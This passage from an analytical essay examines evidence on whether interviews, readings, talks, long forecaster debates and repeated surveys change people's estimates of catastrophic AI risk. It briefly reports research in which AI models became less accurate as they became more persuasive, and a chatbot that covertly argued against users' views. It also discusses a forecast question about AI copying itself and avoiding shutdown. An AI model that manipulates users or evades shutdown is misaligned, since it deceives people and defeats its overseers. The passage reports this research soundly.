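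Gates asked, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", and the main difficulty is that a "yes" could mean people became more worried or less. Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. The gap could be due to chance, but many who reported an effect had not accepted the argument. Some of them may have come away with clearer reasons for thinking the risk was low.

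Nineteen people told Gates during the interview that they had not changed their minds, but seven of them later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have changed their minds afterwards, or meant only that they now thought about the subject more often.

People are also poor at reporting how much something has changed their opinion. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a poll taken before Alabama's 2017 US Senate election. In it, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Most of them presumably meant that they supported him anyway. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, people exaggerated such changes much less if they could first state their overall opinion.

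Gates's interviewees who accepted the alignment argument did not say "yes" more often than the others, so the answer could not have mainly expressed agreement with it. Some may have said yes out of interest in the subject or politeness towards a friendly interviewer. Graham and Coppock suggest asking people what they think now and then what they would think if they had never received the information. That method also relies on guesswork, but it would have shown which way Gates's interviewees thought their views had moved.

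Gates also had no control group, so a researcher who grew more worried in the spring of 2022 because of a new AI model might have credited the interview instead.

Selective questioning distorts some of the other results. Of the 58 people who answered when asked whether they had changed their minds during the interview, 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated, and asked everyone else only in the later interviews. If none of the remaining 39 had changed their minds, the share would fall to 25%. Gates was also less likely to ask sceptics whether they would work on alignment, so the share who expressed some interest (13 of 55) is probably an overestimate for the field.

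Eleven of those 13 later answered the question about new actions, and none reported taking one. Seven of the 28 people who had said they would not work on alignment did report one. If the interested researchers had been as likely to act, there would have been a 4% chance that none of the 11 did. The difference may still be a coincidence, since it is one of dozens of comparisons in the data. Another plausible explanation is that interested researchers wanted a specific problem close to their existing work, and a general conversation did not supply one. Gates concluded that anyone presenting these arguments should also offer concrete projects.

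The question about actions was as vague as the one about beliefs. Gates did not ask what the new action was, so it could have been changing research topic or reading a single article.

### Three warnings and a neutral article

Field's experiment, which assigned readings at random, was better designed than Gates's interviews, but its intervention was much weaker. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. The three warnings were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The neutral passage was a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI.

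After the reading, ratings moved slightly towards more concern, but no more than chance could explain. The effect of the warnings did not differ significantly from that of the neutral article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four.

The warnings may still have had an effect too small for Field's study to detect reliably. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that British adults who read a 200-word persuasive message on a political issue shifted their views by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to about 0.3 points on Field's five-point scale. With roughly 22 readers per passage, Field would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference that small between a warning and the neutral article (assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a person's ratings before and after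 reading).

The choice of text may also matter. In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field to philosophical pieces and ones focused on existential risk, and several wanted more empirical evidence. (A talk by Gates came second.) But one commenter pointed out that researchers can like a text without being convinced by it. The highest-rated introduction, a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, spends little time on AI risk, which may be part of its appeal to sceptics.

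### Would teaching the vocabulary help?

Only 21% of Field's participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, compared with 47% for the alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 37% knew at least a little about it. Participants less familiar with the term were more inclined to call the risks overstated, so Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

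If so, teaching AI researchers the main ideas of AI safety should make them more concerned. But familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of −0.23), and a few unusual participants could have produced most of the correlation.

About 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety, and Field recruited most of these through the fellowship that funded the survey. When asked whether the risks were overstated, the safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 among academics and industry staff. If they also averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged 1.1, those differences alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many presumably chose that work because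 they were already worried.

Most participants were unfamiliar with the term, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Among those who were familiar with it, 29% still thought that future AI systems would be tools with no goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest, so some people evidently understand the argument and reject it.

A course might still raise concern, since many of Gates's interviewees had not thought much about the subject. Field's reading experiment tests this more directly than the correlation does, but a five-minute passage is a poor substitute for a course.

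### An evening at Harvard

In Kestin and Soares' study, participants who knew the least changed their views the most. The event, in March 2026, began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

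Overall, there was an average rise of 6 percentage points, with 61% of people unchanged. The table breaks this result down by how much people already knew about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Previous knowledge of the arguments | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
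| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The pattern is fairly convincing for the first three groups. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the better informed did not simply have less room to raise theirs. The experts' results are harder to interpret. Even if 22% of all such experts would have raised their estimates, as in the group who knew a great deal, there would be an 8% chance that none in a sample of ten did. They were also only self-described experts, and just eight people in the whole sample were academics or faculty researchers.

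Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone who had just heard several new and alarming arguments might decide they had known only a little, while someone who was unimpressed might feel they had already known the arguments. That would create part of the pattern even if what people actually knew beforehand made no difference.

If the pattern is real, it could have causes other than stubbornness among the experts. Someone who has already taken an argument into account should barely change their mind on hearing it again, while someone new to it may have good reason to. The experts might also have noticed weaknesses that newcomers missed. Kestin and Soares suggest that the question about language models may have carried more weight with people who had thought hard about how AI works.

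Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale for the audience as a whole and by 0.8 for those who had known a little. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of genuine updating, but it could equally be a sign of successful persuasion. An hour is a short time to learn about a question on which specialists disagree, and some newcomers may have left more certain than they should have been.

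Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book the talk was based on, and Kestin ran the discussion. They are frank about the study's limitations in their paper, but neither was an independent evaluator. Gates, who conducted the interviews and later judged them useful, was not independent either.

### Who gets the last word

The effect of an argument about AI risk can depend on how it is presented. In AI Impacts' survey of the American public, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people in four polls estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely disempower it, then read an argument for concern and estimated again. In the first poll, which showed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer.

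The team removed the counterarguments from the main poll of 500 people. This time 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The gap between 20% and 15% is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The evidence that counterarguments matter is also provisional, because it comes from comparing separate polls, and the first poll was small. AI Impacts calls the whole project "small and scrappy".

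At Harvard, by contrast, estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. Readers in the first AI Impacts poll saw the objections last and got no reply to them. An organiser could probably get the result they want by choosing who speaks last, so a fair test would have to vary the order.

As a control, the AI Impacts team also included a claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, though it was also among the three worst at raising estimates. Ratings of how convincing a text is, like those in Field's survey and Gates's pilot, may therefore be a poor measure of whether people have followed the argument.

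The argument that many experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. But the participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the experts' figure was reassuring to many of them. Those who trusted the experts would have been right to lower their estimates, even though the text was meant to alarm them.

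The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more often when they used a slider than when they used buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. This random movement would make more people appear to have changed their minds than really had. People also gave lower initial estimates when they had to choose from buttons that included "less than 1%".

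### Talking compared with reading

Gates and Field measured change differently, so comparing their results doesn't show that conversation works better than reading. Gates asked interviewees whether they had changed, and half reported a lasting effect. Field measured readers' opinions twice and found hardly any change. If Field had asked readers whether the passage had affected their beliefs, many might have said yes.

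Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned members of the British public to read a persuasive message on a political issue written by an AI model or to have a conversation about the issue with the model. The conversation shifted opinions 41% more than the message with one model and 52% more with another, a difference of about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

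The conversations' advantage over the message may come partly from containing more information, since they lasted nine minutes on average and the message was only 200 words long. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a larger shift in opinion didn't mean that people had received better information.

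Conversations seem able to change beliefs even when they aren't meant to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model. When the model was not told to persuade and only offered relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by about 12 points, roughly as much as when it tried to persuade. Halving the length of the conversation did not detectably weaken the effect. If AI researchers respond the same way, an interviewer who only informed them could change their beliefs nearly as much as one who pushed for a particular conclusion.

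The participants in all these experiments, and in Gates's interviews, agreed to have the conversation, usually for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and after eight weeks it had made little difference to their views. Most AI researchers will never have an hour-long conversation about catastrophic risk, so such conversations would affect the whole field much less than they affect the people who take part.

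Researchers discussing their own field may also differ from members of the public discussing politics, since they know more and have more to lose. Gates had the impression that established researchers have more developed worldviews than younger people and need more dialogue to fit a new idea into them. Gates also thought that the interviewer's friendliness, status and familiarity with the field affected how open people were. Gates conducted all the interviews, so they did not test this, but it fits how the warning about mirror bacteria spread between scientists who already respected one another.

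The newcomers among Gates's interviewees may nevertheless have been the most affected. Almost all of the 12 people who reported a new action had never heard of AI alignment before, which is consistent with the pattern at Harvard. Field's readers are a partial exception, because most of them were also unfamiliar with the main ideas but hardly changed their views. They read for five minutes and had nobody to answer their objections, whereas the Harvard newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. An hour may be too short for researchers who already know the arguments, and in a later study forecasters who disagreed about AI risk debated it for eight weeks.

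## Long debates between worried and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict world events, has given people who disagree about AI weeks or months to answer each other's objections, longer than an interview or an evening talk allows. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar reports that 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate short-term forecasts about world events.

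Participants deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Rewarding accuracy alone works badly for this subject, because nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, and those who predicted survival would have to wait until 2100 for theirs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out the problem of slow feedback a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

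Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite the rewards, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Critics thought the tournament had been a poor test of argument. One participant, Damien Laird, noticed that people commented less over the months. Another, Peter McCluskey, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was more important than sceptics thought. The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and much more help.

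### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second attempt, which ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the disagreement. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the tournament and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

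The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on the risks. Most of them also attended three sessions where they could question specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's views. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The institute paid them by the hour, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31.

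The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

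The two groups' medians moved slightly towards each other, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the worried group's. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One more sceptic changed an estimate only to correct a typing error. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% entirely through a change by the person in the middle of the group, who lowered their estimate because influential people had begun to take the risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were reacting to it. Two others who lowered their estimates, one of them from 60% to 30%, gave similar reasons. There was no comparison group that skipped the debate, so nobody can say how much the debate itself contributed.

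A few people did change their minds because of the debate. One sceptic, whose initial forecast was one in 100 million, realised during a call that they had a roughly 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They therefore raised it straight away and ended at one in a million, a hundred times the original figure.

Other adversarial collaborations seem to have changed people's beliefs more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some credited studies they had run with their opponents, whereas the forecasters could exchange arguments but had no experiment to run.

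### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement, and the simplest was that the two groups had not listened to each other. At the end, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. The worried group's summary of the sceptics' case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups mentioned, for example, that killing every human would be very hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical.

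The sceptics also summarised the other side fairly well, but they left out the worried group's argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed this omission. It matters because the argument concerns which outcome people should expect if they know nothing else.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems about right, because people can repeat an argument without having thought through what would follow if it were true. But the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so ignorance of the arguments no longer plausibly explains their low estimates.

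### How to score a crux

The two groups might also have disagreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. To find out, the institute asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the risk of catastrophe. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and asked participants how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

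Those answers also determine what a forecaster must believe if the event does not happen. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%, gives some event a 15% chance, and would raise the 3% to 10% if the event happened. The cases in which it happens contribute 0.15 × 10% = 1.5 percentage points of the 3%. The other 1.5 points must come from the 85% of cases in which it does not, so the forecaster's estimate should then fall to 1.5 / 0.85, or about 1.8%.

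A good crux must be reasonably likely to happen, and it must make a real difference if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a score called value of information. For a move from an old estimate *p* to a new one *q*, the size of the change is:

*q* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

Moving from 3% to 10% gives 0.0530, and moving from 3% to 1.8% gives 0.0031. Weighting each by its probability gives the score:

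0.15 × 0.0530 + 0.85 × 0.0031 = 0.0106

A question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would get the maximum score, which for this forecaster is 0.135. The crux scores about 8% of that maximum, which is respectable for this project. For the median person in the worried group, the best of the 2030 questions scored about 5% of that person's maximum, and for the median sceptic about 10%.

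A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together, so the institute also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

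The forecasts of two participants, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael, illustrate the calculation. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the institute combined into 22%. At that probability, the gap should shrink by about one point on average. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the question closes about 5% of the disagreement.

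Even this small convergence depends on averaging the two forecasts of how likely the discovery is. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to fall on average. The expected gap shrinks only if Blake's forecast of the discovery is closer to the truth. So the best crux would partly settle a disagreement about AI in the 2020s but leave most of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved.

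### What would change their minds by 2030

The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the worried group put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: worried group | Chance it happens: sceptics | Chance of catastrophe if it does: worried group | Chance of catastrophe if it does: sceptics |
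|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
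| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

Sceptics said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their concern far more than any theory had. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, and two said they would raise theirs to 5%, one of them from 0.02%. But most sceptics thought such a demonstration very unlikely, so they did not expect to change their minds.

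Some people in the worried group would have found the same demonstration reassuring. One would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that if people had tested a system that powerful and survived, the AI was probably on humanity's side. Others thought the demonstration would show that testers were doing their job, or would prompt governments to act. A public demonstration might therefore bring the two sides closer, though partly by calming the worried group.

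The mathematics question was whether AI would supply the key ideas for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the worried group did, but neither side expected it to matter much. This suggests that such an achievement would be unlikely to settle the argument about AI's dangers.

Of the questions about 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became more worried, but seven of the nine who answered the question about alignment researchers would completely ignore a change of mind by those researchers. One sceptic explained that if these researchers "don't convince me now", there was little reason to follow them later. The worried group would change their views a great deal if alignment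 researchers became less worried, but much less in response to a change among superforecasters.

Rosenberg and colleagues think people were mostly treating their peers as a source of information. If a careful colleague becomes alarmed, something alarming has probably happened. This is sensible, and specialists came to take mirror bacteria seriously in a similar way, after hearing about them from scientists they trusted. But it can slow a group down if everyone waits for everyone else, because the first person to change their mind has to do so on the evidence alone.

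### Much closer over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would do terrible harm within a thousand years. Terrible harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group.

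The two groups differed mainly in when they expected the harm. The worried group gave it a 35% chance before 2100 and about 4% afterwards. The sceptics gave it 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. (These medians come from separate questions, so they do not add up to 30%.) The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

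The sceptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but still thought humans would stay in charge for another 350 years. Some argued that a few important tasks would still need people, as happened for years with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would improve more slowly than software, or that companies and governments would choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the worried group.

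The agreement over a thousand years is less impressive than it looks, because the list of harms is broad and hardly anyone would claim to know what life will be like in 2900. But the sceptics' answers do show that people can think extinction by 2100 very unlikely and still be considerably concerned. Several objected to being called sceptics, and one said that even a 1% risk was high. A government could therefore persuade both groups to support some of the same precautions without changing anyone's forecast.

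### Worldview, or the burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group gave such reasoning more weight and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

A forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on the starting point. One worried participant observed that sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried forecasters listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, each with an independent 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other gives 97%. But the items are rarely independent. A government that prevents one failure may well prevent the next, and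 an AI that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat them all.

The tournament provides some support for the idea of a general difference in outlook. Experts there gave higher estimates than superforecasters did for every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and pandemics, although the gap was widest for AI. Similarly, toxicologists who rated one hazard high tended to rate unrelated hazards high. But Rosenberg and colleagues inferred this explanation from what the 22 people in their study wrote, and did not test it directly.

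Readers of the online summary offered other explanations. One suggested that the worried group might trust long arguments only when the subject was AI, which would make the difference special pleading. Another thought people's style of argument came from the position they were defending. Nothing like advanced AI has ever existed, so anyone who predicts disaster has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can cite the historical record.

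Researchers could test both suggestions by asking the same people about mirror bacteria, where the argument for danger also relies on several theoretical steps and has no precedent to support it. If the AI sceptics were equally sceptical of that argument, the worldview explanation would look much stronger. If they accepted it, their objection would seem to be to the arguments about AI in particular.

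A third reader concluded, more harshly, that an argument that fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. The reader added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, since they would have to accept that their work was less important than they had believed. The point about incentives is reasonable, but a good record of forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

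### Checking the forecasts in 2025

In 2025, three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute checked which group had been more accurate by scoring the answers to 38 short-term questions, which covered climate technology and other subjects as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated the progress of AI.

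Both groups were years off in forecasting when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2022 the superforecasters expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

The experts, who had been more worried about AI, were closer on that question. But one question is weak evidence, and the more worried and more sceptical groups had similar overall accuracy. The comparison also doesn't show whether the most worried members of each group were more or less accurate than the rest.

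Short-term accuracy was unlikely to settle the debate, because the two groups often made similar predictions about the next few years and disagreed only about what would follow. The error about AI progress should still trouble the sceptics somewhat more, since one of their main arguments was that dangerous AI would take a long time to arrive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute has continued to collect such predictions from a standing panel, including some about AI catastrophes.

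### Who took part, and who did not

The institute chose people for the 2023 debate because they disagreed strongly, which made agreement less likely. Every sceptic had finished the 2022 tournament with an estimate below 1%, and anyone the arguments had already persuaded was not eligible. People with estimates between 1% and 10%, who might have been the easiest to move in either direction, were mostly absent.

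The worried group came from a fairly small network. The institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded both the project and much of the work on mirror bacteria. It then looked for other AI safety researchers and people who studied related subjects. Sceptics may therefore have heard one community's version of the case for concern. With only 11 people on each side, a few different choices could also have changed which cruxes ranked highest.

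Participants' predictions about their own reactions are also unreliable. The worried group spent about ten minutes on a question about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, and the median member said such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When they later spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median answer was 17%. Many also expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

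The most important gap in this evidence is that only two of the sceptics were experts of any kind. Superforecasters do not build AI systems, so they could have accepted the case for concern without giving up a project, a salary or a reputation in the field. Their resistance is therefore hard to explain by self-interest, but it is also weak evidence about AI researchers, who know more about the technology but have more to lose by deciding that it is dangerous. Repeating the project with 11 sceptical AI researchers, including some who worked on the systems in dispute, would be a much better test of whether long debate can change scientists' beliefs about their own work.

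## How AI researchers' risk estimates have moved since 2016

The forecasters in the eight-week debate had each other's arguments but little new evidence, whereas AI researchers as a group have had years of new evidence. Between 2016 and 2024, AI went from beating champions at the board game Go to holding conversations and writing working computer programs. Researchers answered only one question about catastrophe in the same form from 2016 to 2023, and their median answer did not change. This suggests that progress by itself does not convince researchers that AI is dangerous.

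### Four rounds of one survey

The question comes from a survey of people who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The results of the last round came out in September 2026, about two years after respondents answered.

The survey asks about catastrophe in two ways. In the outcome question, respondents divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The extinction question, which first appeared in 2022 and has more than one version, asks for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

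| Round | Question | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Outcome is "extremely bad" | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | Outcome is "extremely bad" | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | Outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% (mean 9%) |
| 2023 | Extinction, from AI advances in general | 1,321 | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| 2023 | Extinction, because humans cannot control AI | Part of the 2,778 | 10% |
| 2024 | Extinction, version uncertain | 1,580 | 10% or more |

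Only the first three rows report answers to the same question. Grace mentions that Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to conference authors in 2019 and found a median of 2%, so the figure has fluctuated without showing a trend.

A median can stay the same while opinions change, particularly when people answer in round numbers. Suppose 35 of 100 researchers say 1%, 30 say 5% and 35 say 20%. If 14 of the least worried then switch to 20%, the median is still 5%, although the mean has risen from about 9% to 11.5%. In the actual surveys, the typical researcher became less hopeful between 2016 and 2023 but no more inclined to expect extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the typical researcher in 2016 gave "extremely good" outcomes a 20% chance and moderately bad ones 10%. By 2023 the figures were 10% and 15%.

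The 2022 and 2023 rounds are the most useful to compare, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023 that share ranged from 38% to 51% across all versions of the questions. On the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, it can't have been above half, because the median answer was 5%. So after those releases the share was at most two points higher than in 2022, and may have been as much as ten points lower.

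The 2024 round may be the first to show a rise. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, which puts the median at 10% or more (Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). But the phrase he quotes appears in every version of the extinction question, so it doesn't identify which version his figure comes from. If it was the general version, the median at least doubled in a year. If it was the version about losing control, the median may not have risen, because 51% had already given at least 10% in 2023. His paraphrase fits the general version better, so a rise seems more likely than not.

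Alexander also reports that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. That is only three points more than in 2022, so nearly all the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT.

### What the wording does to the answer

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. A terrorist could also use AI to design a virus, for example. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet researchers' median estimate for it in 2023 was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the groups were large enough that the wording probably explains the difference, because naming a mechanism gives people something to picture.

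A third version of the question, new in 2023, asked about extinction within the next 100 years. Its median was 5%, the same as for the version with no time limit. AI Impacts treats the similarity of the answers as a sign that the finding is robust, and it does show that no single odd phrase produced the 5%. But people with a definite view of the risk should usually give a lower number when the question adds a deadline, unless they think nearly all the danger falls within the century. Some respondents may have chosen 5% just to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

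The institute behind the eight-week debate found in 2023 that question format had a far larger effect. People who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, and listed the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was one in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Both formats influence the answers, because tiny probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, while seeing a list of rare events encourages people to give tiny probabilities.

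Wording also affects forecasts of progress. In 2023 the survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The equivalent date for every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

Thomas Dietterich and other critics object to what the questions ask about, according to Scientific American. A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not their main worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), argues that surveys asking for predictions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

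The two surveys are more compatible than their titles suggest. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5% chance could easily call misinformation the bigger worry. The open question measures what comes to mind first, which reflects researchers' priorities more than the probabilities they assign. It is a good test of whether AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but not of whether they think extinction is possible.

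All this makes any single estimate doubtful. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy if the wording stays the same, because a misleading question should bias answers by roughly the same amount each time.

### Why the same question needs the same people

Even with the same wording, each round surveys a new sample. The 2023 round recruited authors from six publication venues, while earlier rounds used two. The field has also grown, and its average can rise when worried people join or fall when worried people leave, without anyone changing their mind. The average can also stay the same because as many people have become less worried as have become more worried.

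Researchers can tell these cases apart by questioning the same people repeatedly in a panel survey. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is a 10. Panellists assigned a probability to each level, then did so again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters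 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of forecasts.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

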